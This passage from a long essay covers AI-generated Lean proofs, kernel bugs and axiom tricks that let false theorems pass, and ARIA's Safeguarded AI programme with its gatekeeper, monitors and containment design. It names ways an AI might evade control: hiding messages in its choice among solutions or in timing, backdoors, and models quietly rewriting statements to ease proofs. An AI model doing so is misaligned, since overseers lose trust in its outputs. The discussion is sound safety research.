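On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open mathematical problems. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the results (about 156) came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI withdrew three results and another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

One of the proofs with a Lean certificate settled the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can be satisfied together from puzzles in which almost none can. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. It follows that for many practical optimization problems, even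 finding an answer slightly better than current methods give is NP-hard.

Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. Before Lean, mathematicians might have spent years deciding whether to believe such a paper, but with a certificate they could accept the theorem first and try to understand it later.

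OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false on 26 October. Anthropic posted its own the next day in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also with a Lean version. Both algorithms count the solutions to a 3-SAT problem, which goes further than deciding whether one exists. The website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels the text as primarily AI-generated and lists human understanding of it as "some parts".

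In November OpenAI settled how many operations a Fourier transform needs in the standard theoretical model. The transform splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in mobile phones and MRI scanners. The model counts steps that each form a weighted sum of two earlier values. The method in use since 1965 takes on the order of N log N steps for N samples. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the minimum grows as N√(log N), apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. An outsider has rebuilt and rechecked the Lean version of the proof.

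These results are evidence that people can safely use the conclusions of an AI system whose reasoning they cannot follow. Mathematics is the easier case, however, because mathematicians had agreed on what these questions meant long before the AI answered them. There is no such agreement on what it means for a power grid or an AI agent to be safe, so a safety proof may need a specification far longer and harder to judge than the nine lines about the zeta function.

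### How a checked proof can mislead

In July 2026 several people disproved de Moura's claim, made that February, that "a proof cannot be gamed". First, Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug in Lean's kernel. According to Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit it only from a program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted. The developers released a fix on 22 July.

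Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof had no steps marked as unfinished, and Lean accepted it. It relied on the kernel bug that also defeated the program Comparator. The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose definition includes a list of smaller trees. The kernel skipped a check for some of these types. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and reported it.

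One remedy is an independent checker such as nanoda. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents another, written in Lean so that its developers can prove parts of it correct. That work has uncovered one soundness bug. If Lean's logic is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean cannot prove that consistency. Verifying a checker can therefore show that its code follows the logic, but the logic's consistency must still be assumed.

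The Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page reports that this experimental checker correctly rejected all 49 bad proofs and accepted 100 of 102 good ones in a shared set of tests. Wrongly rejecting a good proof is inconvenient, but accepting a bad one is dangerous. The checker could still accept a bad proof that the tests don't include.

Outside checkers are now used mainly by experts. By February 2027, the Lean FRO plans to add a simple command that rechecks a project with several kernels, and to include Comparator with Lean. It also wants help from AI research teams with access to the newest models. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann also suggests proof checkers as a target for ARIA's cybersecurity funding. This makes sense because someone could use the same AI that found these bugs for researchers to find another and keep it secret.

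A false theorem can also come from a false assumption. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a very short proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof used a function that extracts part of a text. When the starting position was extremely large, the function's definition in Lean returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The researchers used the definition to prove that the result was empty and the compiled version to prove that it was not. From this contradiction they could prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

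The kernel had made no mistake. The proof used native_decide, a shortcut that runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. The command #print axioms lists every axiom behind a theorem, including any added this way. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three: equivalent statements are equal, one can choose an element from anything that is not empty, and grouping objects by a relation makes related objects equal. Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation. The Lean developers fixed the faulty function within five days of the report.

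### When the words mean something else

A theorem may not mean what its name suggests, even with a perfect kernel and only the standard axioms. Suppose somebody redefines the power symbol so that aⁿ always equals 1. "Fermat's Last Theorem" could look exactly the same on the page, but the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ would now mean 1 + 1 = 1, which is false, so the theorem would take one line to prove.

Definitions written in good faith can also surprise people. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so mathematicians don't have to prove at every division that the divisor isn't zero. A specification might require the hospital robot's braking distance, v²/2a, to be at most 1 metre. If the robot has no brakes, a is zero, so Lean calculates a braking distance of zero and the robot meets the specification. The author has to add the condition that a is greater than zero, and a reviewer has to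 notice if it is missing.

*Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes another problem that AI adds, where language models rewrite a statement into one that is easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent. Comparator can catch this if a person has already written a trusted version of the original statement. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers uses such statements and lists a solution only after Comparator has checked it against the original problem.

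For a new result, someone must first write or approve the trusted statement. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Such checks are feasible because the work depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not the length of the proof. The Lean FRO is also building Palomar, a public registry that records each result's exact statement, the libraries it depends on and reviewers' comments.

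In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read the Lean statement carefully and found it to be a correct version of the intended result. Its bound is weaker than the paper's but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main bound tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The theorem is still true and important to theorists because it concerns how running time grows for ever larger problems, but this algorithm will never speed up a neural network verifier.

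A Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, examines a November proof about how many operations are needed to multiply matrices. The auditors rebuilt the proof from scratch, and both Lean's official checker and nanoda accepted all 95,910 of its declarations. But OpenAI had formalized a related lower bound only for one kind of computing network, not for general circuits, and the auditors wrote the missing step themselves.

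### Rocq and Isabelle

Lean is younger than its main rivals, which have the stronger record in verified software. The developers of the CompCert compiler used Rocq, then called Coq, and the seL4 team used Isabelle. Rocq has a logic close to Lean's and also treats proofs as terms. In Isabelle, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel's functions can create, so the system doesn't normally need to keep the whole proof.

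Isabelle also builds inductive types outside its kernel from simpler principles, whereas the kernels of Lean and Rocq handle them directly. A mistake like the one behind the Collatz "disproof" would therefore be less likely to make Isabelle accept a false theorem. However, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post on the "disproof", acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

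Lean's advantages are its unified library, its usefulness as a programming language, and the amount of AI development that now centres on it. Each new proof gives AI provers more material to learn from, which attracts more users. But if most AI-written proofs depend on Lean, they will share its weaknesses. Nanoda and Lean4Lean can catch errors in the official kernel's code, but they implement the same logic, so they could not reveal a flaw in it.

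## The guaranteed-safe AI coalition and its first critics, 2023–2024

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a safety theorem follows from its assumptions, but somebody first has to describe the relevant part of the world and define safety in mathematical terms. By 2023 several researchers had separately proposed ways to do this for advanced AI. In 2024 they published a common programme called guaranteed safe AI.

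### Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture

On 20 December 2022, David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, set out one of these proposals in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Eric Drexler's related proposal, *The Open Agency Model*, keeps planning, decision-making, action and auditing separate instead of merging them into one opaque process. Drexler noted that the same highly capable model could still fill every role.

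In Dalrymple's design, AI services help people write a world model and state what they want. Another AI then searches for a plan, and a formally verified program calculates how badly the plan could turn out in the world model. The system carries out the plan only after people review it, and only for a limited time.

The world model is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Suppose one plausible model of a chemical plant gives a plan a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a leak, another gives it 2 per cent, and the allowed limit is 1 per cent. A planner that puts 90 per cent of its confidence in the first model calculates an average risk of 0.29 per cent and accepts the plan. Dalrymple's verifier uses the worst case, 2 per cent, and rejects the plan.

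The proposal depends on four hypotheses. People must be able to understand a world model that is accurate enough. There must be a list of measurable features that make a catastrophe unlikely if they all stay near zero. AI must make the checking practical soon enough, and it must be possible to limit how far ahead the system plans. Dalrymple found all four plausible and expected any failure to show up before deployment. That expectation is easier to accept for the checking, which either finishes or doesn't, than for the world model, which could omit something important without anyone noticing.

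Others took up the idea in 2023. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Gabin Kolly explained it in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* in April, and in May *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency* proposed open-source projects to start building it. In December, *Gaia Network* proposed a more incremental version. By March 2024 Dalrymple had renamed the idea Safeguarded AI, which is also the name of the ARIA programme that funds it.

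### Tegmark and Omohundro's "only path"

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research made the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as people can.

Tegmark and Omohundro started from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They wanted to extend this to physical equipment. Chips would run only certified programs, drones would not take off without a proof of safety, and DNA synthesizers would refuse uncertified orders. A terrorist who used AI to design and spread a virus would then face a barrier at every stage.

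They expected neural networks to discover algorithms but not to run the finished systems. They argued that neural networks are especially good at learning, and that once a network has learned a good method, other AI could extract it and rewrite it as ordinary code that can be formally verified.

AI would also have to find the proofs. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, so dividing a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. If each step offers two choices, a 40-step proof has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, candidates, while two separate 20-step proofs have about two million in total.

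The "only path" argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if there is no proof that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI might find it.

The logic is valid, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can find the proof. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so a proof that goes through them one by one would be too long to use. A system may therefore be safe even if nobody has proved it. The theorem also applies only to the mathematical description of a computer, so an attacker might exploit something the description leaves out.

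### The 17 signatories

The UK government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There Dalrymple, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell realised how similar their research plans were, and they call the meeting a key cause of the paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Participants drafted it at a workshop, and it appeared in May 2024 with 17 authors, most of whom had already worked on some part of the problem.

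| Signatory | Institution in 2024 | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| David Dalrymple | ARIA | Open Agency Architecture |
| Max Tegmark | MIT | Provably safe systems |
| Steve Omohundro | Beneficial AI Research | Provably safe systems |
| Yoshua Bengio | Mila and University of Montreal | AI that learns how probable different scientific theories are |
| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | "Provably beneficial" AI that learns what people want |
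| Sanjit Seshia | UC Berkeley | Safety specifications for whole systems that contain neural networks |
| Christian Szegedy | xAI | AI that translates mathematical texts into checkable form and learns to prove theorems |
| Jeannette Wing | Columbia University | Trustworthy AI |
| Joar Skalse | University of Oxford | Limits of using rewards to express what people want |
| Alessandro Abate | University of Oxford | Automatic design of provably safe controllers |
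| Joseph Halpern | Cornell University | Mathematical definitions of causation |
| Clark Barrett | Stanford University | Reluplex, the neural network verifier |
| Joshua Tenenbaum | MIT | World models written as probabilistic programs |

The other four were Ding Zhao of Carnegie Mellon University, Tan Zhi-Xuan of MIT, Ben Goldhaber of FAR AI and Nora Ammann of Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems. Goldhaber and Ammann coordinated the project.

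### Why they thought testing could not suffice

Dalrymple and colleagues accepted that testing can support a numerical estimate of risk. In their example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, so one might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That conclusion is too generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about three million miles without a failure.

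More test miles cannot remove the assumption that future driving conditions will resemble those in the tests. Other drivers, for example, might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. Knowledge of how the system works can strengthen the estimate. If two sensors each fail independently once in a thousand cases, both fail only once in a million. But this calculation doesn't apply if fog can blind both at once.

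An attacker could also give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger, and more tests would be unlikely to find it. The signatories concluded that dangerous systems need a safety argument based on an explicit model of the world, with the burden of proof on the developer. They compared AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence that better theory helps, but bridge engineers relied mostly on estimates and safety margins, not formal proofs.

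### Three scales of rigour

Every guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a specification and a verifier. In the paper's formal definition, an AI's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, and the specification assigns a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy π and a world model m. The verifier calculates or estimates that score, and the system passes if the result is within a permitted range. For the hospital robot, the score might be the probability of touching somebody, with a permitted maximum of one in a million.

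The score must have a limit that the system can reach. An AI told to keep the risk below one in a million can stop once it has done so, but an AI told to maximise an unlimited quantity always has a reason to push further.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each part by how much safety they would give if they worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
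| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions remain hidden in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks interpret some human concepts | 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No numerical guarantee | 6: a search that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the risk, with a proof short enough for people to read |

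Only the top three verifier levels give strong guarantees. At level 8, the verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much remains unchecked. At level 9, it proves that the true risk is no higher than a stated figure, which may be zero, though the proof can be too long for anyone to read.

One system can mix levels, for example by using a precise model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. But the scales rank levels by safety, not feasibility. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification, and a level 4 world model would need a proof that it is consistent with the laws of physics.

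### Where the signatories differed

Tegmark and Omohundro argued that even a superintelligence could not do what is provably impossible, but a paper they co-wrote eight months later also allows for weaker assurances: a limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes reliable only as computing power grows. It says there may be other routes to safety and recommends funding testing and interpretability as well.

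Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to replace neural networks with verified code, whereas "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) doesn't specify how to build the AI, because the verifier can check its outputs. The paper argues that modelling the world may be easier than explaining the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a good player's skill, but this analogy helps only where the world has similarly simple rules.

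Bengio's approach learns its world model from data, while Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to build theirs from physics. Russell's approach makes the AI uncertain about human goals, so that it has a reason to ask people and accept correction. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" presents these as one family, but the failure of one would not necessarily be evidence against the others.

### Activity after the paper

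Goldhaber and Omohundro published a list of possible projects, and Omohundro explained the design in a talk that Horizon Events published. Ammann answered the main critics in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, speaking for herself and not the other signatories. ARIA funded projects in the programme, and by May 2026 Ammann was writing the agency's plans for Safeguarded AI. Bengio has since founded the nonprofit LawZero. Research on assurance cases still cites the 2024 paper, including *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

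### Can a model cover the physical world?

Doubts about provably safe AI are older than the coalition. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories. Ammann limits the programme to AI that cannot discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. This restriction answers Goertzel's objection, but it also gives up the claim that proof can control an AI no matter how intelligent it becomes.

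Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrated the point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land it. Their proof covered errors in the program but not a broken transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

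Dickson also objected that advocates promised a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the 2024 paper calls for a measurable limit on risk and lets the specification include probabilities. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier paper better than the 2024 one.

The most important reply is that a model can be correct without being precise. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and perhaps more. The hospital robot's model, for example, allows a person to take any path at up to 2 metres per second. Nobody has to measure the person's exact position and intentions, so Dickson's demand for complete data about the starting conditions does not apply.

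But cautious assumptions can make the robot less useful. If the model allowed people to run at 10 metres per second, they could cover 15 metres in the 1.5 seconds the robot needs to stop. The robot travels another 2 metres in that time, so it would have to react to anyone within 17 metres and might never get down a busy corridor. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library and attended the workshop where participants drafted the 2024 paper, doubted that useful models of this kind were feasible. He called the claim "risible" in a comment below Ammann's post.

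Ammann's own example is evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that they can be sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beat most of the people it was meant to beat, but nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error.

Ammann would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup controller if events depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can check whether they still hold.

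A backup controller also makes the proof easier because, before each step, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over shortly afterwards. This suits a robot or a power grid, but a backup controller cannot take back a dangerous document once people have read it.

The signatories had anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They argued that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. But such an AI could succeed with a model that no human understands, correcting its mistakes as it went. A safety proof needs a model that people can examine and that accounts for dangerous mistakes in advance.

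### DNA and the human body

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI would not produce biochemical designs unless they were provably safe for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dickson tried to estimate how far researchers were from fully modelling a human body or brain. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion more complex cells, and a virus can act over years. In 2024 scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

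Omohundro replied, also below Ammann's post, that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the synthesizer would provably make nothing else. He said the proposal had never involved automatically judging which sequences are safe. Checking a sequence against a list is much more feasible, because it requires no knowledge of biology. The list would also slow research on new sequences, since the board would have to assess each one.

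The stronger claim does appear in the 2023 text, so the critics did not invent it. The 2024 paper contains both versions. One passage describes a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and another describes an AI verifying that the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit. The objection seriously weakens the second version but does not refute the first.

Ammann suggested an intermediate approach. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could model whether any of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. The model would cover only a patch of the cell's surface about 100 nanometres in radius. If none of the proteins can help the virus enter, there is no need to simulate the body. Ammann accepted that a rule based on this test would also block some useful gene therapies and that the full plan was beyond current capabilities. The test would also miss other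 dangers, such as a sequence that codes for a toxin.

### Can anyone specify harm?

An appendix to the 2024 paper offers a provisional definition of harm. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the context sets a default utility. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative would have led to a better one.

Suppose the default for a hospital patient is 0.8, and the right drug, delivered on time, would lead to 0.9. If a robot brings the wrong drug and the patient ends up at 0.5, the robot has caused harm. If it brings the right drug late and the patient ends up at 0.85, it has not caused harm, because 0.85 is still above the default. With a default of 0.88, the late delivery would count as harm. The definition is precise, but somebody still has to choose the numbers, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that it would be challenging to apply in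 a complex world. They also warn that an easily measured substitute for harm may stop matching real harm once a capable AI optimises for it.

Dickson chose a harder case, a chatbot that must never misinform anyone. Even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, and a chatbot's developer cannot know who will pass on its answers or where. Ammann largely conceded the point, writing that the approach is not promising for chatbots and is better suited to electricity grids and supply chains. Engineers can define the states to avoid in such systems without defining harm in general.

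An AI could still hide a message to its human users in an otherwise correct solution. If 1,024 solutions are equally acceptable, its choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. Ammann proposed requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A reader pointed out that the AI could still send information by varying how long it took to answer, so the proof would have to cover timing too. The requirement also rules out most ordinary work, since few useful questions have exactly one correct answer.

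### Large models, real machines and the timing of AI's help

Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal verification. Ammann and Omohundro agreed, but said they wanted to verify a model's proposed actions, not its parameters. The objection is therefore a strong one against trying to prove a language model safe, but it does not apply to a system that checks the model's outputs.

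Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that people would settle for AI that only supplies tools and solutions. A few lines of code could turn such an AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot. In response, Omohundro proposed building checks into the equipment the agent would need. Those checks would protect only the equipment that has them, so the proposal depends on very wide adoption.

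Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Its chips might contain a defect or a backdoor, and a user of an online chatbot cannot inspect the computer running it. Ammann proposed cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. These could replace some inspections, but people would then have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. Tegmark and Omohundro had themselves listed provable tamper detection as an unsolved problem.

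Dickson accepted that AI would help to find proofs but expected its help with models and specifications to come too late. Ammann answered that AI assistants could suggest parts of a model and look for surprising consequences while people kept control of the result. Ammann also noted that AI provers' success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. Later progress, including Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, has borne out the optimism about proofs. But Dickson had already conceded that point, and success in pure mathematics is little evidence that AI can write a trustworthy model of a hospital or a cell.

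### The demand for a demonstration

Hatfield-Dodds's broadest complaint was that advocates talked about narrow, well-understood systems when arguing that guarantees were feasible, but about general AI when arguing that they were urgent. Different people often made the two arguments, but that did not make the combination more convincing.

Ammann replied that many narrow applications, such as verified software, protected power grids and safer laboratories, could together limit the damage a hostile AI could do, even if nobody could prove anything about its intentions. This is a reasonable case for the research, and HACMS had already shown that part of it was possible. It is also a much smaller claim than Tegmark and Omohundro's, because an AI could still cause harm by persuading people or by using unprotected equipment.

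Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old, and said the projects that ARIA and others were funding would test the programme.

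## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme as first designed, 2023–2025

The British Parliament created ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to fund research at the edge of what is technically possible. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors the agency. Each programme has a director, who chooses the research and may change its direction before the results are clear.

David Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, ARIA's second programme, which had a budget of £59 million. The programme held its first workshop in December 2023. Dalrymple published the first programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety*, in February 2024, and ARIA invited proposals from April. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, became scientific director that August, according to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024).

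By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted AI to manage a real system, such as a power grid or a supply chain, more efficiently and more reliably than current methods, with a proven limit on the risk. Full use of the AI in that system had to be worth billions of pounds.

### The gatekeeper, step by step

Dalrymple called the proposed safeguard a gatekeeper, a system built with the help of AI that lets another AI system act only where somebody has proved it safe or put a limit on the risk. For example, if a power grid operator wanted AI to decide when thousands of batteries should charge and discharge, the gatekeeper would allow only the decisions that met this condition.

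Grid engineers first describe the lines, the weather and power demand to AI assistants, which turn these descriptions into a world model. Other assistants extract equations from scientific papers and figures from measurements. People review every change in a shared record, much as programmers review one another's code. Dalrymple wanted to limit these assistants to roughly human ability, while the AI that looks for controllers and proofs could be far more capable than any person. This difference makes sense because people have to review the world model but not the proof.

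The engineers and other affected people also write the specification. In Dalrymple's example, the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be less than 1 in 10,000. If the controller cuts power to one district to save the rest of the grid, an injury there counts only if that district would otherwise have kept its power. Lives saved elsewhere don't offset the injury. A controller that does nothing meets this specification, so the engineers need a separate specification of how well the grid must run.

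A powerful AI then trains a controller and searches for a proof certificate. If the search finds a situation where the controller breaks the specification, the developers add it to the training examples and try again. ARIA assumed that the powerful AI would be too dangerous to release, so it planned to keep it in a secure facility and let out only the controller and its certificate. To guard against hidden messages, ARIA also wanted a proof that the solution was the only correct one.

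A formally verified proof checker accepts or rejects the certificate. If it accepts, people still have to decide whether the controller's benefits exceed its risks before putting it into service.

While the controller runs, a monitor compares incoming measurements with the world model, particularly with the assumptions used in the proof, and a simpler backup controller stands by. In one version of the design, a fast verifier confirms before every action that the backup could still rescue the grid afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over at once, which is safe because the verifier's previous check covered the current state.

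ARIA soon allowed weaker guarantees as well. In a revision of the thesis, Dalrymple admitted that it was uncertain whether AI could find the proofs, and added methods that only estimate the risk, with an error that shrinks as computing power grows. The weakest of these methods is at level 7 on the verification scale that Dalrymple and colleagues had published in 2024, just below the levels that give strong guarantees. Adding these methods made success more likely but made it less clear what a "safeguarded" product would guarantee.

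### A certificate for a vaccine store

Dalrymple's list of certificates includes the supermartingale, a function of the system's state whose average value never rises from one step to the next. Unlike a Lyapunov function, it may rise on some paths if it falls enough on others, so it suits systems that involve chance. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads an ARIA project on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, which can express requirements about the order of events, such as "after every alarm, the temperature eventually returns to normal".

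Suppose a controller cools a store of vaccines, and i is the number of degrees by which the store is too warm. At each step the temperature goes up one degree with probability 1/3 and down one degree with probability 2/3. At 0 the store has recovered and the episode ends safely. At 10 the vaccines spoil. An AI offers this certificate:

V(i) = (2ⁱ − 1)/1023

V is 0 at the safe end and 1 at failure. The checker has to confirm that its average doesn't rise from any state in between. From 5 degrees, for example, V is 31/1023. It moves to 63/1023 with probability 1/3 or to 15/1023 with probability 2/3, and the average of these is (21 + 10)/1023 = 31/1023, exactly the value it started with. The same holds for every state from 1 to 9, because

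(1/3)(2ⁱ⁺¹ − 1) + (2/3)(2ⁱ⁻¹ − 1) = 2ⁱ − 1

If the store starts at 1 degree, V starts at 1/1023. When the episode ends, V is 1 if the vaccines have spoiled and 0 if they have not, so its average then equals the probability of failure. The average never rises, so this probability is at most 1/1023, or about 0.00098. The checker needs only nine short calculations and the values at the two ends.

Suppose, however, that the real store warms up with probability 0.4 instead of 1/3, perhaps because staff open the door more often than the engineers assumed. From 5 degrees, the average of V is then (0.4 × 63 + 0.6 × 15)/1023 = 34.2/1023, which is more than 31/1023, so the proof no longer applies. The actual probability of failure from 1 degree is

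(1.5 − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 0.0088

This is nine times the certified limit. The checker correctly proved a theorem about a store that warms up a third of the time. The error is in the world model, so a better checker could not have found it. The effect is large because the error compounds. To fail, the store needs nine more rises than falls, and the higher figure makes each rise a third more likely relative to a fall.

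One remedy is to put the uncertainty into the model. If the engineers can say only that the chance of warming is at most 0.4, the AI can offer the certificate (1.5ⁱ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1) instead. This certificate holds for every value up to 0.4, even if the value changes from step to step, and gives a limit of 0.0088. In its theory call, ARIA asked for a language that can express this kind of uncertainty. But if the hospital allows only one failure in 1,000, the original certificate meets that requirement and the new one does not, so the hospital has to buy better cooling or measure the store more carefully.

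The monitor is of limited help here because it detects the error slowly. It has to observe about 440 steps to tell 0.4 from 1/3 with a 90 per cent chance of detecting the error and at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. An episode that starts at 1 degree lasts fewer than five steps on average, so the monitor needs about 100 episodes. The probability that the vaccines spoil in at least one of them is nearly 60 per cent. Monitoring works better against large and sudden departures from the model, such as a broken compressor.

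### Where the £59 million was to go

ARIA divided the work into areas and invited proposals for each. The sums in the calls add up to about £57 million.

| Area | Task | Planned funding | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Design a mathematical language for world models, specifications and certificates | Up to £3.5m for the first phase, about £1.9m for the second | 22 projects |
| Platform | Build software that implements the language, with interfaces for its users | £14.2m | 3 to 6 planned |
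| Social integration | Work out who decides on acceptable risks, and how | £3.4m, then £1m | 2 to 6 planned |
| Machine learning | Build the AI that helps with models, finds proofs and trains controllers | £1m for proposals, then £18m | Up to 5, then one nonprofit |
| Applications | Try the approach on real problems | £5.4m, then about £8.4m | 9, then 2 to 4 planned |

Dalrymple designed three of the demonstrations to answer three common objections: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that AI trained to meet such a specification could not compete economically, and that nobody would use such AI even if it could compete. The theory and platform areas addressed the first objection, the machine learning area the second, and the applications area the third.

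ARIA started with theory because most of the plan depended on it. Epidemiologists and grid engineers use different kinds of mathematics, so it is hard to prove anything about a situation that involves both fields, such as a lockdown that changes the demand for electricity. ARIA wanted one language for more than a dozen kinds of model, and hoped it might become as widely used as SQL, the standard language for databases. In the most ambitious version, the language would express a combined model of every process that matters for protecting humanity from catastrophe.

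ARIA expected to fund 10 to 16 theory projects but chose 22. It let researchers change problems along the way, and judged them partly by a confidential survey of how much the teams used one another's results. This is a sensible way to run a young field of mathematics, but work that other mathematicians find useful may never be usable by a grid engineer.

The platform teams were to begin in June 2025 and work for 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first 12 months on whether to continue. Their software would keep the history of every model, check certificates in several formats, including Lean proofs, and return a counterexample or a useful error message when a proof failed. ARIA required the theory and platform teams to publish everything under open licences. It hoped that rival companies and countries would one day use the same tools to check claims about one another's AI, which they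 would be reluctant to do if one of them owned the software.

Social integration covered how much risk is acceptable, which can't be settled by proof. ARIA wanted to adapt tools such as the societal risk curve, which nuclear engineers use to set a lower permitted frequency for accidents that kill more people. A regulator might accept an accident with ten deaths once in 1,000 years, but one with 100 deaths only once in 100,000 years. ARIA also asked for ways to settle disagreements between groups with different tolerances for risk, and to share the gains if safeguarded AI replaces workers.

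### The £18 million organization

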